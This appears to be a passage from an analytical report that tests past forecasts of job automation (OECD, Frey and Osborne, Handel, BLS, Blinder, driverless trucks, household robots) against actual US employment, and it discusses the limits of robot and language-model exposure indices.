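The OECD concludes that its estimates were good predictors of employment growth, but machines may not have caused the whole 12-point gap in growth between riskier and safer occupations. In 2012, 74% of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. Over the next seven years, the less educated group's share of the working-age population fell by four percentage points. Employers may have added fewer people in risky occupations partly because fewer people were looking for such work. The OECD also gives no growth rates from before 2012, so readers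 cannot tell whether the gap was new.

Comparisons between countries do not support using the risk estimates to forecast total employment. The share of jobs at high risk of automation ranged from 6.5% in Norway to 34.6% in Slovakia, but employment did not grow more slowly in countries with higher risk or in countries that added more robots. Workers in risky occupations did lose some job security. For every ten additional points of risk, workers' time with their current employer, adjusted for age, fell by about a month over the seven years.

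### Which flagged jobs shrank

Handel examined 27 occupations that widely cited works on automation had described as vulnerable to robots and AI, and divided them into two groups. The first contains ten occupations that older computer technology had probably not affected much, such as truck drivers, cleaners and fast-food workers. The second contains 17 occupations, such as telemarketers and cashiers, where any effect of AI would be mixed with the effects of older office software, self-service or offshoring.

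| Jobs | Growth, 1999–2009 | Growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| All US jobs | 10.5% | 6.6% |
| Ten flagged jobs, mainly newer robots and AI | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Seventeen flagged jobs, older computing as well | 7.1% | 2.7% |

The first group was level with the average in the first period and 7.3 points ahead in the second. The second group was 3.4 points behind, then 3.9, so its slow growth mostly continued an earlier trend. The data for the two periods come from slightly different databases, so small differences between the periods mean little.

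Seven of the 27 occupations show that the warnings were more accurate for some jobs than for others. These seven are not a random sample. The table also includes Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities of automation.

| Occupation | Probability, 2013 | Growth, 1999–2009 | Growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −36.6% | −50.9% |
| Welders | 0.94 | −16.6% | −0.9% |
| Forklift and industrial truck operators | 0.93 | −3.8% | +0.8% |
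| Freight and stock movers | 0.85 | +4.9% | +27.5% |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 0.79 | −0.5% | +8.9% |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | −30.4% | −41.3% |
| Journalists | 0.11 | −19.6% | −28.3% |

Telemarketer numbers fell as forecast, although they had already been falling fast. Journalist numbers also fell, which was not forecast. The four manual jobs were forecast to decline, but none shrank by more than 1% over this period.

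The pattern holds for the other manual jobs on the list. Not counting surgeons, ten of the 27 occupations are mainly manual: the four in the table plus fast-food workers, janitors, housekeeping cleaners, landscapers, shelf stockers and farmworkers. Together they grew from 16.1 million jobs in 2008 to 18.2 million in 2018, an increase of 12.7%, nearly twice the rate for all jobs.

Surgeons had a forecast automation probability of only 0.004 in 2013, yet their numbers fell by 30%. The decline began before the AI breakthroughs of the early 2010s, and Handel thinks other forces probably caused it. A forecast can therefore be counted as wrong because jobs declined, even if no machine took the work.

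The forecast for freight and stock movers was the most striking false alarm. Handel describes how warehouse automation could lower retail prices and increase online shopping, so that total warehouse employment rises even though each warehouse needs fewer people. He adds that online shopping would stop supporting employment in this way if it stopped growing while automation continued. A forecast that was wrong after ten years could then prove correct after twenty. Amazon's plan to sell twice as much by 2033 without adding US staff would be a step in that direction.

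Robot exposure indices and Frey and Osborne both rate forklift operators as highly exposed. BLS counted about 635,000 operators in 2019 and projected 652,000 for 2029, but O\*NET's figure for 2023 was already 770,800. If the counts are comparable, the occupation grew by 21% in four years, a period that included the pandemic boom in deliveries.

Handel's list includes only occupations that someone had flagged as at risk from automation, so it can reveal false alarms but not jobs that machines took over without anyone predicting it. His figures for actual employment also stop before robotaxis and the latest warehouse robots spread.

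### Official projections and jobs that could move abroad

BLS regularly projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead. For Handel's occupations as a group, it projected growth of 7.8% from 2008 to 2018, close to the actual 7.5%, because large errors in both directions cancelled out. BLS projected a fall of 0.8% for freight and stock movers, whose employment grew by 27.5%, and a fall of 2.9% for programmers, whose employment fell by 41.3%.

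Anthropic judged that official projections had been right about direction but had added little to a simple extrapolation of past trends. The figures in Handel's article allow a rough check for 26 of his 27 occupations, by comparing the BLS projection of growth from 2008 to 2018 with a forecast that repeats the occupation's growth rate from 1999 to 2009.

| | BLS projection | Repeating the past |
|---|---|---|
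| Occupations where this forecast was closer | 13 | 13 |
| Average error | 14.7 points | 19.3 points |
| Average error without interpreters | 14.2 points | 14.3 points |

The number of interpreters had nearly tripled in the first decade, and no sensible forecaster would have expected that to happen again. Excluding interpreters, the two methods are practically tied. These occupations come from a list of jobs that people feared for, so the tie may not hold for ordinary jobs.

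BLS projections were least accurate for occupations that shrank steeply. Five of the 26 occupations shrank by more than 20%: telemarketers, programmers, surgeons, journalists and ticket agents. BLS projected growth for two of them and declines of no more than 11.1% for the other three. Extrapolating the past trend was more accurate for all five. Frey and Osborne argued that BLS projections lag behind technology. Their argument fits these five occupations better than the manual ones. For truck drivers and welders, BLS projections were more accurate than the past trend.

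Index makers sometimes check their measures against BLS projections. Anthropic reports that for every ten-point rise in its measure of observed exposure, the BLS growth projection for 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower, and treats this as some validation. At that rate, projected growth for programmers, who score 75%, would be about 4.5 points lower than for a job that scores zero. BLS projections have barely beaten a simple extrapolation, so agreement with them is weak support. Nor does it show whether the index misses the effects of robots, unless BLS analysts have anticipated those effects better than the index has.

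Estimates of offshoring followed a similar course. In 2009 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that roughly a quarter of US jobs could move abroad, but a decade later most of the jobs he had identified had kept growing, according to Anthropic. Like Frey and Osborne, Blinder estimated how many jobs could go, not how many would. He treated work that people must do at a particular place as hard to offshore, a distinction that also matters in language-model indices. His list therefore left out most builders and drivers, and the jobs he wrongly flagged were mainly ones that people could do from a desk.

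### Driving

Experts first underestimated how soon machines would be able to drive, and later expected drivers to lose their jobs sooner than they have. Frank Levy and Richard Murnane were two of the economists who classified truck driving as non-routine in 2003. The next year, they gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task whose rules would be very hard to write down. Handel dates the change in expert opinion to 2005, when self-driving vehicles succeeded in a public demonstration. The demonstration took place on a desert course without traffic, but people soon had reason to doubt the broader claim that computers could not learn to drive. Twenty years later, Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of driverless taxi rides a week.

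The 2004 view that computers could not drive trucks held up well as career advice for a long time. The number of heavy-truck drivers in the US rose from 1.80 million in 2008 to 2.03 million in 2019. A 25-year-old who started driving trucks in 2004 for that reason would have had more than 20 years of work by 2026, although the reasoning was wrong.

Later forecasters made the opposite error, overstating the size of the risk before anyone could test their timing. Some estimates put three million US driving jobs at risk from self-driving trucks. Handel points out that this figure covers a broad category that includes drivers who also make sales. Heavy-truck drivers account for 1.7 million jobs in the data he uses, and some of them, such as cement-truck drivers, do not work the long motorway routes that suit driverless trucks best.

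The timing was also too early, since driverless trucks were still running in very small numbers in 2025. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that forecasters go badly wrong when they jump between the separate time scales on which technologies develop and spread. He says it usually takes ten to twenty years just to get from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration. A forecaster who treats the demonstration as the start of mass use leaves out the later stages.

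Even fast growth can take a long time to affect employment. If ten driverless trucks were on the road, their number doubled every year, and each replaced two drivers, they would have replaced 640 drivers after five years.

| Years from now | Driverless trucks | Drivers replaced | Share of two million drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 320 | 640 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 10,240 | 20,480 | 1% |
| 15 | 327,680 | 655,360 | 33% |

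If a fleet of machines doubled every year for 15 years, a forecast of mass displacement could look like a false alarm after ten years and correct after fifteen. Real fleets are unlikely to double every year for that long, but the example shows why the apparent accuracy of a forecast about an early-stage machine can depend heavily on when it is checked.

### Household and general-purpose robots

Forecasts of household robots have a worse record than forecasts about driving. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected published predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive, and plotted each against the year it was made. In 1983, TIME quoted a Wall Street analyst who thought personal robots would not have a real market for another decade. In 2005, South Korea's information minister predicted that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues conclude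 that these and many other forecasts have so far proved too optimistic, though some in their collection are not yet due.

Bold predictions are more likely to appear in print and to attract a collector's attention, so the collection may overstate how wrong the average expert was. The forecasters also seldom defined "robot". Machines that clean floors have been on sale for years, so the Korean minister's forecast could be scored as partly correct. A stricter definition would require a machine that can do several household tasks, and Rivière and Denain found in early 2026 that robots were not yet in commercial use for most household tasks. They did find commercial robots that move through public places, including food delivery robots in several cities.

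The record of past forecasts is a good reason to doubt any confident date for a household robot. It is a weaker reason to think such robots will never arrive, because forecasts can be repeatedly too early about something that does eventually happen. Bhamidipaty and colleagues themselves think the evidence for general-purpose robots is growing.

Cleaners have low exposure scores, and their employment has so far been fairly stable. Between 2008 and 2018, the number of janitors rose by 1.2% and the number of housekeeping cleaners fell by 0.3%. Growth was slow in both jobs, but it had also been slow in the previous decade, so it can be explained without household robots.

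### Testing an index against the past

Researchers can compare a new index with past outcomes instead of waiting ten years for new ones. Anthropic did this for its robot index and found that jobs more exposed to robots had larger declines in pay and employment over the past 50 years than other jobs. This fits studies of factory robots, in which workers doing routine production tasks fared worse. The comparison is still weaker evidence than a successful forecast, mainly because the rater already knew the outcomes.

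Claude rated the tasks in 2026, after learning from decades of text about robots in car plants and warehouses. An economist building the same index in 1976 would have had to guess which tasks robots would be able to do. Similarly, an index based on expert opinion in 2004 would have given truck drivers a low score, while Claude gives them a high one. A retrospective test uses knowledge from 2026 to explain outcomes from 1976 onwards, so it can't show how well anyone could have predicted them. Webb's historical test of patents has a milder version of this problem, because nobody can rewrite the text of an old patent once the outcome is known.

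Other trends could also produce the result. Workers exposed to robots tend to have less education and lower pay. The pay gap between more and less educated Americans widened for part of this period, and economists have attributed this to several causes, including office computers. An index that ranked jobs by how little schooling they require might therefore pick out the jobs that lost pay, even if it contained no information about robots. To rule this out, a researcher would compare exposed and unexposed jobs with similar schooling, and check whether pay in each exposed job began to fall behind when robots arrived there.

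Today's lists of jobs and tasks add another distortion, which could make the index look better or worse. If robots took over most of an occupation's tasks in the 1980s, the remaining workers may now do only what robots can't, so the occupation would get a low score despite its large job losses. Occupations that disappeared are not on the lists.

By Anthropic's estimates, robots can't yet do about 26% of physical work, and that share has shrunk by about 2% a year. If the rate had been constant for 50 years, the share in the mid-1970s would have been

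26% ÷ 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 71%

so robots would already have been able to do about 29% of physical work at that time. This sounds high for the machines of the 1970s, although a rater who imagines a factory designed around them might defend it. The real pace probably varied a great deal from decade to decade, in which case the average is a poor guide to the next one.

At the same rate, the share of physical work that robots can't do should fall from 26% to about 21% by 2036 (26% × 0.98¹⁰). A fair test of this forecast would need the same task list and the same standard for "can do". If a newer model that applied a looser standard rated the tasks in 2036, the share could fall even if the robots hadn't changed.

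### Misses among manual jobs

A low language-model exposure score would lead to a missed substitution if readers took it to mean an occupation was safe and robots then replaced the workers. Past forecasts contain few clear examples of this error, partly because the best-known forecasts of the 2010s took robots into account. Frey and Osborne gave most manual work a high probability of automation, and the OECD put most manual occupations in the riskier half of its ranking. Forecasts that flag nearly all manual jobs will miss few that are automated, but they raise many false alarms.

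The 2004 view of driving, which left out machines that learn from examples, came closest to being a failed forecast. The omission took about two decades to matter for any large group of drivers, and at first it mattered only in a few cities. A language-model index used today could similarly give good guidance for years and then quickly become unreliable in some places.

Language-model indices are too recent to test properly. The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues date from 2023, and a check after three years would mostly measure the pandemic's aftermath and the economic cycle. In Gao and Huang's data, occupations with more language work tend to have lower 2013 automation probabilities, with a correlation of −0.40 across 618 occupations. Because the most and least exposed kinds of work have swapped places since 2013, they conclude that an exposure ranking reflects the technology of its time,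 so anyone who uses it as a forecast assumes that the leading technology will not change.

Readers who treat both sets of scores as forecasts of job losses can compare them in 2033, when Frey and Osborne's second decade ends and the 2023 ratings are ten years old. Forklift operators have a probability of 0.93 on the older index and a score close to zero on the newer one. If employment of forklift operators has fallen well behind that of other workers by then because of driverless vehicles, the low score will have misled anyone who took it as a sign of safety. If it has kept growing as it did up to 2023, Frey and Osborne's high score will have been wrong as a 20-year forecast.
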